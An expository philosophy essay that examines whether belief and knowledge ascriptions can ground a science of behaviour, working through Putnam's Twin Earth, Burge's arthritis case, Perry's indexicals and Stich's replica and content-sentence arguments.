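# Can "believes that" and "knows that" ground a science of behaviour? Attitude ascriptions and their dependence on circumstances

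## What belief and knowledge reports say, and how they depend on circumstances

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of predicting and explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Suppose Jones is sitting in front of the television, holding a lottery ticket. The announcer reads out the winning number, and Jones jumps up and rushes to the telephone. Anyone who knows the background can explain this by saying that Jones believes he has won, believes he must contact the lottery commission promptly to collect the money, and wants to collect it. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave this example in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), where he asked whether a science of behaviour could adopt explanations of this kind.

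Philosophers also use "folk psychology" for things that may underlie the practice. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Ravenscroft 1997) lists a theory of behaviour stored in the brain and the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would endorse. The practice exists whether people do it by applying a tacit theory or by imagining themselves in someone else's place.

An attitude ascription is a sentence such as "Jones believes that he has won". The verb gives the kind of state (believing, hoping, knowing), and the "that"-clause gives its content, which is what the state represents. The content determines what would make a belief true or satisfy a desire. Jones's belief is true if he has won, and his desire for money is satisfied if he gets it. People can also be grouped by the content of their attitudes, as Galileo and a modern schoolchild can because both believe that the earth moves. The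 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out that Galileo could have expressed this belief in Italian and it would still be the same belief that English speakers express in English.

### What a science of belief would require

A category can be useful, and sentences that apply it can be true, even if no science uses it. For example, "The birthday present broke the window" may be true and useful to know, but mechanics has no laws about birthday presents. Its laws are about properties such as mass and speed, whereas whether something is a present depends on who gave it to whom.

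A scientific reconstruction of a folk category has to show that the category, perhaps refined, can appear in the generalisations of a scientific theory. For belief, Stich takes this to mean that Jones's belief must have been among the causes of his rush to the telephone, and that laws connecting beliefs, desires and actions must make this causal claim true. Those laws must use the same properties that the everyday explanation names, such as believing that one has just won the lottery. The states must also be beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them, since anyone can take an existing theory and relabel one of its terms "belief".

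Not everyone accepts the causal part of this. Many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century, influenced by Wittgenstein and Anscombe, held that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Davidson with making the causal view dominant.

If the reconstruction failed, that would not show that nobody believes anything. Eliminativists, however, argue that folk psychology is a false theory and that the beliefs it posits therefore do not exist. Ravenscroft doubts that this argument is valid, because people may have reasons independent of the theory for accepting that beliefs exist. In a review of Stich's later book on folk psychology, Marras likewise distinguishes the claim that folk psychology's concepts will have no significant role in a mature cognitive science from the claim that they refer to nothing.

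Philosophers use supervenience to ask what a category depends on. One set of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in shape, weight and arrangement of colours, so those properties supervene on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. But El Greco did not paint the copy, and it will fetch less at auction, so neither being an original nor auction price supervenes on that make-up.

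A replica of a person is a being identical to that person atom for atom, possibly in different circumstances. A subject's circumstances are all the facts outside his or her present internal state, such as surroundings, history, time, place and linguistic community. Are a person's beliefs like the painting's colours, which any replica must share, or like its authorship, which a replica need not share? This question is separate from whether the mind is physical. Someone can hold that physical facts settle everything about the mind and still think that some of those facts lie outside the body or in the past. An ascription is circumstantial if its truth depends partly on the subject's circumstances.

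### Natural kinds: Twin Earth

A natural kind is a kind, such as water or gold, whose samples share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula abbreviated as XYZ. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and passes for water at normal temperatures and pressures. The story is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth match in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. The only relevant difference between them is the liquid that each has been drinking and talking about.

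On Putnam's account, Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's word refers to XYZ, although their communities would need about fifty years to find this out. This is because a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that people in the community generally call that stuff "water". What counts as the same liquid has to be determined by investigation, and speakers can be wrong about it. For example, an Earth speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken.

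Putnam's argument was about words, and he accepted that Oscar and his double were in the same psychological state. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to belief. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Oscar believes that water is wet and his double does not, because the double has never seen or heard of water. The double has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life but is about another liquid. In a case Stich adds, an Earth man of 1700 hears from a trusted source that lizards dissolve in water, and his double hears the same words. No lizard dissolves in H2O, but some lizards on the far planet dissolve in XYZ. The Earth man's belief is therefore false and his double's is true, which is a strong reason to count them as different beliefs.

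The example has a well-known flaw, which is that human bodies are mostly water, so nobody on a planet without water could be Oscar's exact replica. Putnam's other cases avoid this flaw. In one, pans are made of aluminium on Earth and molybdenum on the other planet, where the names of the two metals are also swapped, and only a metallurgist could tell the pans apart. Another case needs no second planet. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had exactly the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms.

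Some philosophers reject the verdict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach objected early on that pointing at a liquid could not have singled out H2O before modern chemistry, and that Putnam had just stipulated that it did. Gabriel Segal argues that people reasoned with concepts such as phlogiston and acted on them although no such substance exists, so the substance cannot have supplied the concept's content. He suspects that the local liquid does not supply the content of "water" either. When experimental philosophers tried thought experiments of this type on other people, the answers varied. That weakens any argument supported only by the verdict seeming obvious, though Putnam also supported his verdict with his account of how pointing fixes reference.

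### The linguistic community: "arthritis"

Putnam's "elm" referred to elms because of how other English speakers use the word. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, based a thought experiment on that kind of dependence. A patient who has had arthritis for years correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

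Burge then imagines the same man living in a different community. He has the same physical history, diseases and pains, hears and utters the same words at the same times, and has the same dispositions to respond. But in this community doctors and informed laymen apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define the word that way.

According to Burge, the man in the second community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or even that he has had arthritis for years. Nobody around him uses the word "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He has a belief about a broader class of ailments, which may well be true. The diseases are the same in both communities, and only the usage differs. Burge held that the argument would work equally well with words for artefacts, colours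 or social roles, so it applies far beyond natural kinds.

Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Segal reply that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh never had the concept of arthritis. On their view he has a looser notion of his own, which is the same in both communities, but in the first he attaches it to the wrong word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, holds that Burge's argument does not come close to showing what both its supporters and its opponents have taken it to show. The looser-notion reply has trouble explaining why the patient gives way to the doctor at once. If he had meant his own broader ailment, his complaint could have been true and the dictionary definition irrelevant. Burge's position also has a gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never settles how badly a person can misunderstand a word and still have the concept it expresses.

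### "I", "now" and "here"

Indexicals are words whose reference shifts with the speaker, the time or the place. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. When he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

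A change of belief seems to explain why Perry stopped. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was the one he would have expressed by saying "I am making a mess", and the explanation fails if another term for Perry replaces the "I". "He came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains why he stopped only on the assumption that he also believed that he was John Perry, and that assumption reintroduces the indexical. A belief about the right person is not enough either. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for a stranger, he could have pointed and truly said "he is making a mess", but he would have pushed his cart faster instead of stopping.

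All the shoppers who have ever been ready to say "I am making a mess" share an inner state, which leads each of them, given ordinary good will, to look into his or her own cart. But each shopper's belief is about himself or herself, so one shopper's belief can be true while another's is false because his sack is intact. Time and place matter in the same way. Lost campers at different lakes may all be ready to say "this is Gilmore Lake", but only some of them will be right. Rip Van Winkle woke in the state in which he had fallen asleep twenty years earlier, and most of what he then believed about himself and the date was false. Perry concluded that philosophers must distinguish the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in it, because what is believed also depends on who is in the state, when and where.

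Everyday usage is less clear about when two such beliefs are the same. Stich concedes that if each of two candidates believes that he or she will win the next election, it is as natural to say that they have the same belief as to say that they have different ones.

Ruth Millikan, and later Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, attacked the idea of an essential indexical. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that most critics had attacked something he never said. His claim was about what a sentence conveys. Jane tells her office-mate Fred that her committee meets at noon. She then sees from her watch that it is almost noon, says "the meeting starts now", and rushes off. Both sentences give the same meeting time, but only the one with "now" lets Fred see why she is leaving. Perry did not hold that Jane needs an inner word for "now" in order to act. Attitude ascriptions depend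 on circumstances whichever side is right about inner words, because this dependence requires only that people in the same state can differ in what they believe and in whether it is true.

### "Knows" and other factive verbs

A verb is factive if it can be truly applied only when its "that"-clause is true. "Knows" is factive, but "believes" is not. Ravenscroft describes an experiment, published by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983, in which a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, children over five typically say the cupboard. They base their prediction on Maxi's false belief, not on where the chocolate is.

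The experimenters were studying how children come to understand belief, but the story also shows how a person can lose knowledge. When Maxi went out, he knew that the chocolate was in the cupboard. Once his mother moved it, he no longer knew this, although the move had no effect on him.

Whether someone knows something depends on outside facts besides its truth. Stich describes a student who writes in an examination that there is no greatest prime number. If the person who told him so was only guessing, the student did not know it, even though it is true. "Sees that" and "remembers that" also depend on circumstances. A replica of a person, built long after the Watergate hearings, cannot remember watching them on television, even if its brain contains the same memory trace as the original's.

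Maxi's belief has the same content before and after his mother moves the chocolate, but the move makes it false. So even someone who thinks Putnam and Burge were wrong about content must grant that replicas can differ in what they know.

### Wide content, narrow content and what explains behaviour

Putnam distinguished wide and narrow senses of "psychological state". Being jealous of someone is a wide state because that person has to exist; a narrow state presupposes no one's existence except the subject's. Philosophers now make a similar distinction about content. Wide content can differ between replicas because their circumstances differ. Narrow content is a proposed kind that replicas always share. Burge and others hold that nearly all content is wide. Segal, Crane and Bach hold that ordinary content is already narrow, and others hold that many beliefs have both kinds.

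Suppose that Oscar and his double are both thirsty and each reaches for a glass. Their bodies move in exactly the same way, but their actions, meaning what they bring about in their surroundings, differ because Oscar drinks water and his double drinks XYZ. Folk psychology explains what Oscar does by his belief that the glass contains water, which his double lacks. Yet the surroundings can affect how a body moves only by affecting the body, and the two bodies are the same. This kind of reasoning lies behind what Stich called the principle of autonomy, which says that psychology should explain behaviour using only properties that replicas share. If two people can be alike inside and differ in what they believe, it is unclear whether belief can explain what they do.

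## Stich's argument from replicas

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich turned this difficulty into an argument against a common expectation about psychology. He called the expectation the belief-desire thesis. It is that the theory that explains human behaviour will make substantive use of the concepts of belief and desire. Stich thought that Hume and Freud both held it, and that everyone who uses the everyday concept of action is committed to it. The argument runs as follows:

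1. The principle of autonomy: a psychological theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person shares with all of his or her replicas.
2. The belief-desire thesis: beliefs and desires are among the causes of actions, and psychological laws that mention those same beliefs and desires make this true.
3. The truth-value premise: if one person's belief is true and another person's is false, the two beliefs are of different types.
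4. Replicas can have matching beliefs, one of them true and the other false.
5. Conclusion: many belief properties cannot figure in a psychological theory that explains behaviour.

A belief property is a property such as believing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). Everyone who believes this has the same belief property, but each person also has their own belief, which could change without the others' changing. Stich calls these individual beliefs tokens. Two tokens are of the same type if they are instances of the same belief property.

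Premises 3 and 4 imply that replicas can differ in their belief properties. The principle of autonomy then excludes those properties from explanatory psychology. The belief-desire thesis is not used to derive the conclusion, but is listed because the conclusion threatens it.

### What the principle of autonomy excludes

Stich also states the principle in terms of supervenience, saying that the properties explanatory psychology uses must supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical properties. "Current" excludes the organism's past and future, so two people with different histories who match atom for atom at some moment count as psychologically the same at that moment. "Internal" excludes relations to the surroundings and facts about outside objects. For example, knowing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta depends partly on how a city is related to a country, so this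 knowledge has no place in explanatory psychology.

Physicalism does not imply the principle, and a dualist can accept it if they think laws of nature tie each mental property to a physical property of the organism.

Stich allows that a person's surroundings can help to explain how they acquired a psychological property. The announcer's voice, for example, caused Jones to believe that he had won the lottery. The principle restricts only the properties that a theory uses to explain behaviour once the person has them.

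Stich gave little argument for the principle in 1978. He cited the past success of theories that kept to it and some basic metaphysical convictions, which he left for another paper. He also reported that every psychologist he had met found it obviously true, including some who favoured explanations in terms of belief and desire and saw no conflict between the two. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) says he offered little support because he thought the principle was intuitively obvious and widely shared. His 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* added an argument about replacing a person with a replica.

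### Knowing, remembering and seeing as hybrids

Stich accepts that replicas do not share all their psychological properties, as the case of the Watergate hearings shows. He does not want to stipulate that remembering, knowing and seeing are not psychological, so he limits the principle to the properties that explain behaviour.

Stich describes "knows that", "remembers that" and "sees that" as hybrids. Each seems to combine a purely psychological part with a non-psychological one. To remember an event, a person must seem to himself to remember it, and the event must have caused his memory trace in the right way. To know something, he must believe it, and the belief must be true and meet whatever other conditions knowledge requires.

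Stich argues that only the purely psychological part of knowledge affects what people do. A student who writes that there is no greatest prime number would give the same answer whether or not his source was guessing. Stich concludes that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant".

The example supports this only for behaviour that is over in a moment. The student writes one answer, and the source of his belief has no time to affect what he does. Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge can explain behaviour, looks instead at actions that take time and can go wrong before they are finished.

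Stich's treatment also contains a tension. He introduces believing as the purely psychological part of knowing, the part a person and his replica share, but the rest of his argument is meant to show that replicas often do not share their beliefs either. The tension is easy to miss in the examination example because the student's belief is about numbers and involves no particular person, place, time or natural kind.

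### Four pairs of replicas

Stich supports the claim that replicas' beliefs can differ in truth value with four cases, each of which represents a large class of beliefs.

In the first, someone has just made a replica of Stich. Stich believes that he has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962, and if asked, both he and the replica would say "Yes, I have." An advocate of the belief-desire thesis would say in both cases that a belief was among the causes of the answer. But Stich's belief is true and the replica's is false, because the replica has never tasted any wine. The truth-value premise implies that Stich and the replica have different belief properties, and the principle of autonomy implies that neither property can explain the answer. The same argument applies to nearly all beliefs about oneself. For example, Jones may believe correctly that he has won the lottery, but a replica of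 him made a moment ago has not won anything.

In the next case, Stich imagines that technicians freeze him one afternoon, store him in Iceland for a century or two and then thaw him, with every atom as it was. Before freezing, he believes correctly that it is the twentieth century and that there are many strawberry farms nearby. When he wakes, he would say the same things but be wrong about both. Because he is then a replica of the man who was frozen, his explanatory properties cannot have changed, so believing that it is the twentieth century is not one of them.

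To discuss beliefs about other people, Stich imagines a distant planet where he has a double. The double also teaches philosophy and has heard lectures on proper names by a man called "Saul Kripke". In the story, Earth's Kripke was born in Nebraska. The other Kripke was born in a state called "South Dakota" there, not the one called "Nebraska", but many people on that planet are wrong about his birthplace. When Stich and his double each say "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska", Stich expresses a true belief and his double a false one.

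In the last case, an Earth man of 1700 falsely believes that lizards dissolve in water, while his double on the planet with XYZ has a true belief. Stich adds that the Earth man might try to dissolve a lizard. The belief-desire theorist would count his belief among the causes of the attempt, but under the principle of autonomy, the property of believing that lizards dissolve in water cannot explain it.

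The four cases are not equally secure. The replica's belief about the wine is clearly false, but it is open to question whether he and Stich have different beliefs or the same belief, each about himself. In the lizard case, the truth values differ only if "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets, which Stich acknowledges is controversial, although he is inclined to agree with Putnam. The Kripke case is the strongest because it is clear that the two men are different people, born in different places, and that each speaker is talking about the one whose lectures he heard.

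### A tension and not a refutation

Stich describes the result as a "tension" between the principle of autonomy and two assumptions that advocates of the belief-desire thesis nearly always make. The first is that everyday statements naming a belief as a cause of an action are often true, and the second is that laws about the belief property they name make them true. He grants that the cases do not show the thesis itself is false, because there could still be psychological laws about beliefs that replicas share.

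According to Stich, these everyday causal statements are most of what makes the belief-desire thesis plausible. If many of them cannot be turned into laws about belief, the thesis begins to look "idle and unmotivated".

Other philosophers have put Stich's conclusion more strongly than he does. Lancaster University's *The Status of Folk Psychology 2* quotes a summary by William Lycan, in which Stich concludes that most or many everyday statements naming beliefs as causes are "without foundation". Stich's paper leaves room for those statements to be true. Davidson, for example, held that beliefs cause actions but that the laws underlying this causation are not about beliefs. Stich says that Davidson is therefore not an advocate of the belief-desire thesis, so the argument does not apply to his view. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich says that his "official" thesis was only that scientific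 psychology should not use the everyday notions of belief and desire. That thesis could be true whether or not beliefs exist.

### Could an inner belief be doing the work?

Stich thinks the most tempting reply is to treat belief as he treated knowledge. Perhaps believing that Kripke was born in Nebraska is also a hybrid of an inner belief that all replicas share and some relations to the outside world. Psychology could then use the inner belief and ignore the relations.

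Philosophers at the time would have expressed this reply with the terms "de re" and "de dicto". On one definition, a belief ascription is de re if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can never make it false, and de dicto otherwise. Stich's cases are not de re in this sense, because Stich may believe that Kripke was born in Nebraska without believing it of Kripke under another description, if he does not know that the description applies to Kripke.

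Burge proposed a different definition, which does favour the critic. Suppose Brown believes that all prosperous rug dealers in Los Angeles are Armenian, and infers that the most prosperous one is Armenian without knowing who he is. Brown's conclusion is a de dicto belief. If Brown knows the dealer well, he can have a de re belief about him, because he has a real relation to the dealer beyond having a description that fits him. All of Stich's cases involve beliefs that are de re in this sense.

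Stich finds "real relation" too obscure to settle anything, so he restates the issue in terms of what he calls autonomous beliefs, those a person must share with all replicas. The critic needs to show that every non-autonomous belief consists of an autonomous belief plus outside relations. Stich says nobody had produced such an analysis, and that the best-known attempts to reduce de re beliefs to de dicto ones would not help. David Kaplan's, for example, relied mostly on beliefs that replicas need not share. Stich admits he cannot prove the analysis impossible, but he thinks it is up to the belief-desire theorist to provide it.

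The critic can answer that a person's non-autonomous beliefs depend both on what is going on inside him and on how he is related to the world, so there must be some analysis of how the two combine. Stich grants this but denies that the inner part would be a belief. Two replicas share the inner part, yet their beliefs refer to different people, places or times and differ in truth value, so the inner part does not determine a reference or a truth value. Stich infers that being in that inner state "has no truth value, is not referential, and does not represent anything", which he thinks is more than enough reason not to call it a belief.

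That conclusion does not follow. The sentence "I am hungry" does not by itself determine who is hungry or whether it is true, but each utterance of it refers to someone and is true or false. The inner state could work in the same way. The property Stich shares with his double would not pick out either Kripke, but Stich's own token of the state would refer to the Kripke whose lectures he attended. Stich has shown that the shared property does not fix a reference, but not that a particular person's state of having that property lacks one. Perry's distinction between the state a believer is in and what he or she believes is consistent with this account. Stich says in a note that he was delighted to find "a very similar view" in Perry's paper after he had finished his own, although the two drew different conclusions. Other philosophers accepted the demand for something that replicas share and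 tried to meet it with narrow content.

### Does a difference in truth value mean a different belief?

The truth-value premise sounds like common sense, and Stich first presents it that way, but in an appendix he withdraws the appeal to common sense. Critics had pointed out to him that people have several ways of deciding whether two beliefs are the same. In the case of the two election candidates, whom he calls Jones and Smith, everyday usage allows either answer. Stich concludes that "the intuitions will not bear the weight".

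His account of the frozen man has the same problem. Stich writes that on waking the man would "still believe" that it is the twentieth century, which is the ordinary way to describe someone who has kept a belief. Maxi's belief about the chocolate, which became false without seeming to change, raises a similar difficulty. If the truth-value premise applies to one person at different times, as it does in the freezing case, Maxi acquired a different type of belief while out playing, without anything happening to him. Someone could avoid this result by including the time in what Maxi believes, so that he believes one thing about the cupboard at noon and another about the cupboard at one o'clock, but that is a theory about belief, and everyday usage does not require it.

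Stich therefore rests the premise on a theory. He says that it holds on any view that meets two conditions:

- Belief is a relation between a believer and an abstract object, such as a proposition.
- The abstract object represents the world as being a certain way, so that the object and the actual state of the believer's world together determine whether the belief is true.

On such a view, it is natural to say that two people have the same belief when they are related to the same object. If they live in the same world, their beliefs must be both true or both false, because the object and the world together determine whether a belief is true. Stich says his thesis is best understood as the claim that autonomy conflicts with the belief-desire thesis when beliefs are of this kind.

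Not every theory of belief meets the conditions. Stich discussed Jerry Fodor's view that belief is a relation to a sentence in an inner "language of thought". This view conflicts with autonomy if an inner sentence has the same reference and truth value in every head, but not if its reference can vary from head to head, as the reference of "I" varies from speaker to speaker. Stich suspected that Fodor would let the reference vary in order to avoid the conflict.

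David Lewis's account of belief causes more trouble for the premise. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) uses "de se" for beliefs in which people ascribe properties to themselves. *Primitive Self-Ascription* explains that Lewis took the objects of both these beliefs and de dicto beliefs to be properties, not propositions. On this view, Jones and Smith each ascribe to himself the property of being the next election winner. Since they are related to the same abstract object, they have the same belief, which can be true of Jones and false of Smith.

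Lewis's objects are still representational. Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes them as depicting the world from the subject's perspective, whereas propositions depict it from no particular perspective. But they do not meet the last part of Stich's second condition. The property of being the next winner and the state of the world do not together settle whether the belief is true, because that also depends on who has it. So the truth-value premise follows from belief being a relation to something representational only if what is represented is the same for everyone, which is the point in dispute between Stich and someone who says that the two candidates agree.

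If Lewis is right, the wine and freezing cases no longer support Stich's conclusion. Stich and his replica both ascribe to themselves the property of having tasted the wine. The frozen man ascribes to himself, both before and after he is frozen, the property of living in the twentieth century near many strawberry farms. Replicas would share these beliefs, and psychology could use them without violating the principle of autonomy. The beliefs would also have truth values, although Stich expected that the inner part of a belief would not.

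The Kripke and lizard cases are harder to handle this way. Slater (1999), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, quotes Lewis as holding that beliefs "are in the head" but agreeing with Perry that de re beliefs generally are not. This is close to the escape Stich considered, with self-ascribed properties as the inner beliefs. But *Is there a problem of the essential indexical?* argues that proper names and natural kind terms raise the same problem for the traditional picture of belief as "I" and "now" do. If so, a philosopher who says the two candidates share a belief needs a reason to deny that Stich and his double share one about "Kripke".

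### How critics have answered

According to *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, the argument attracted a fair amount of attention, very little of it favourable, in the decade after Stich published it. By then Stich had restated it with the premises that explanatory properties must supervene on the current internal state and that everyday belief properties do not. His example was his own belief that Eisenhower played golf. His double's belief is about another statesman in a far corner of the universe, so the two beliefs have different truth conditions. This version does not require one belief to be true and the other false, since both statesmen may have played golf. It still assumes that beliefs with different truth conditions have different contents, and some critics denied that this assumption is consistently part of common sense.

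Other critics rejected the principle of autonomy. Kitcher (1985), in *Narrow taxonomy and wide functionalism*, objected that Stich holds psychology to standards of classification "that other sciences routinely rise above". Stich had appealed to the past success of theories that obey the principle, but if successful sciences often classify things by their relations to other things, success does not favour autonomy.

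Two philosophers defended the use of content in psychology by looking at how people explain computers. Dietrich, in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, describes working out how an unfamiliar calculator works. Entering 1, 2, +, 3, +, 4, + produces 10, whereas entering 1, 2, 3, 4, + produces 7. A good explanation is that the calculator stores numbers in a stack, and that each "+" removes the top two and puts back their sum. This explanation requires treating the machine's internal states as representing numbers. Dietrich concludes that a computational psychology must also attribute content to people's internal states.

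Dietrich does not reject autonomy. He holds that he and his duplicate compute the same function, so their states have the same content. On his view, both have thoughts about Dietrich's great-grandmother, even if only Dietrich has the right causal connection to her. This may give psychology a kind of content, but probably not the everyday kind. If the duplicate lived on a distant planet and had a great-grandmother of his own, people would ordinarily take his thoughts to be about her rather than Dietrich's great-grandmother. The belief-desire thesis concerns beliefs as ordinarily understood, so content that ignores causal connections does not rescue it.

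Wallis (1990), in *Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science*, considered the 1983 version of the argument in the light of several computational systems and psychological examples, and judged it unsound. He called his reasoning the conjunction argument, and thought it also made computational explanation in cognitive science more plausible. He took Stich to conclude that the predictions and explanations of content-based theories fall outside cognitive science altogether. This is broader than Stich's 1978 claim, which was about many ordinary belief properties. A defence of content in computational theories could therefore defeat the broader claim but leave the 1978 argument unrefuted, for the same reason that Dietrich's does.

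Stich's later view of psychology creates a further difficulty. In *Replies to Critics*, he says that he had naively assumed that all serious scientific psychology would turn into computational theories, and that this has not happened. He now grants that several flourishing branches appear to use the everyday notions of belief and desire, including research on biases in how people form beliefs and on how children come to understand other minds. He was answering objections to other arguments in his 1983 book, but the admission also bears on the autonomy principle. If everyday beliefs depend on circumstances as his four cases suggest, then either these branches are succeeding without obeying the principle, or they are not really using the everyday notion of belief. Stich thinks the second possibility unlikely, though he says that philosophers have not yet studied these sciences closely enough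 to be sure.

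## Stich's argument from how we choose the content sentence

Stich's second argument, in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, does not rely on the principle of autonomy. It starts from how people choose the sentence that follows "believes that", which Stich calls the content sentence. He argues that speakers choose it by comparing the believer with themselves. He thinks these comparisons are too vague and too dependent on who is making them for a science to use.

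### What a belief report means

According to Stich's chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" claims that Andrea has a belief and acts out an utterance of "lead floats on mercury" to show which belief it is. The word "that" refers to this performance, much as it can refer to a rude gesture in "the boy went like that". Stich took this treatment of "that" from Davidson's account of "Galileo said that the earth moves", and the idea of acting out the utterance from Quine, who called the reporting of other people's words "an essentially dramatic act".

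On this account, "S believes that p" means roughly that S is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause the speaker's own utterance of "p" if the speaker said it now. The "if" matters because probably nobody has ever sincerely said that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, yet everyone understands the claim that somebody believes it. Stich explains "normally" by a causal pattern that he thinks most assertions share. He avoids defining it as sincerity because a sincere utterance of "p" seems to be one caused by the belief that p, which is what he is trying to explain.

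Stich had once hoped to say exactly when two beliefs are identical in content, but he came to think that no such definition exists. For example, the more physics a child knows, the better the case for saying he believes that E = mc², but there is no natural place to draw a line. Stich also cites experiments in which people are quicker to judge that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, which suggests that they categorise things by comparing them with typical examples. He admits that these experiments have no direct bearing on belief.

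People compare belief states in three main respects:

- **Causal pattern:** how each state would interact with perception, other mental states and behaviour.
- **Surrounding beliefs:** how far the two people's related beliefs agree. Stich calls this ideological similarity.
- **Reference:** whether the words that the two people would use to express their beliefs refer to the same things. This can depend on the history of a word or on how a community uses it, as in Putnam's and Burge's cases.

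How much weight each respect of similarity gets depends on the conversation. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba if the subject was climate, and more like Cuba if it was politics. In the same way, two quiz-show producers who want to keep little Alice from winning the prize may rule out a question about Einstein's equation because "she knows that E = mc²". If Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, the same producers would probably deny that she believed it.

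This explains why everyday usage gives no clear answer about the two election candidates, whose beliefs are alike in causal pattern but differ in reference. The account needs an extra rule for such cases, however. A man being attacked by a bear curls into a ball, while an onlooker who thinks "he is being attacked by a bear" runs for help. So when the onlooker reports that the man believes he is being attacked, the state with the matching causal pattern is the one the onlooker would express with "I". Stich suggests that speakers make this substitution by linguistic convention. The convention is plausible, but it does not follow from the idea that belief reports are comparisons.

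One objection is that some belief reports are so precise that changing a single word can make them false. Stich replies that comparisons can be precise too. A visitor to a gallery may call two portraits very similar even though only one sitter wears earrings. An expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not call them very similar if the forger had left out the earrings.

### Mrs. T

Stich's best-known example is Mrs. T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. He describes her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, an earlier chapter of the same book. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. She still talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, first forgetting recent events and later what a president does and who George Washington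 was.

Some weeks before her death, when asked "What happened to McKinley?", she could still answer that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die. She did not remember what dying was, and could not say whether she had died herself. Stich simplifies the case by supposing that she had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever.

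Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Yet the state behind her answer had lost none of its causal potential. If someone had restored her other memories, it would have interacted with them just as it used to. A theory that classifies states only by their potential causes and effects, which Stich calls a narrow causal account, therefore implies that she kept the belief. Stich concludes that everyday belief reports also depend on what else the person believes. This dependence is gradual, since there was no moment at which Mrs. T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated.

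Nothing outside Mrs. T had to change for her to lose the belief, and a replica of her would have lost it too. So her case, unlike Twin Earth, does not conflict with the principle of autonomy. It raises a difficulty for a science of belief that would remain even if Putnam and Burge were wrong.

Stich then changes the context. Mrs. T sees her husband strapped to a chair, apparently receiving electric shocks. Experimenters tell her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes McKinley was assassinated. He thinks the judgement changes because her ability to draw inferences now matters, rather than the beliefs she has lost.

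Alternatively, in both scenes Mrs. T may remember that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true without understanding it. That would explain her answer and her choice of button, since the instructions repeat the sentence. If so, people who say in the second scene that she believes McKinley was assassinated are speaking loosely, and the example is weaker evidence that the truth of a belief report changes with context.

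Stich's evidence for his 1983 account of everyday belief reports consisted of his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. Experimental philosophers have since found that people's intuitions vary, which has made him doubt that evidence. He now thinks it is dangerous to assume that the account is right.

### Children, remote cultures and animals

If a belief report compares the believer with the speaker, its truth depends on the speaker as well as on the believer and the believer's circumstances. Such reports will work best for believers who resemble the speaker. Stich's example of a believer unlike the speaker is Fido, a dog who chases a squirrel down an alley and then barks at the foot of an oak. It is natural to say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree. A sceptic then points out that Fido would behave the same way towards a machine that looked and smelled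 like a squirrel, and that he does not know that squirrels are animals. It no longer sounds quite right to say that he believes there is a squirrel up there. According to Stich, the same sentence about Fido is true in the first conversation and false in the second.

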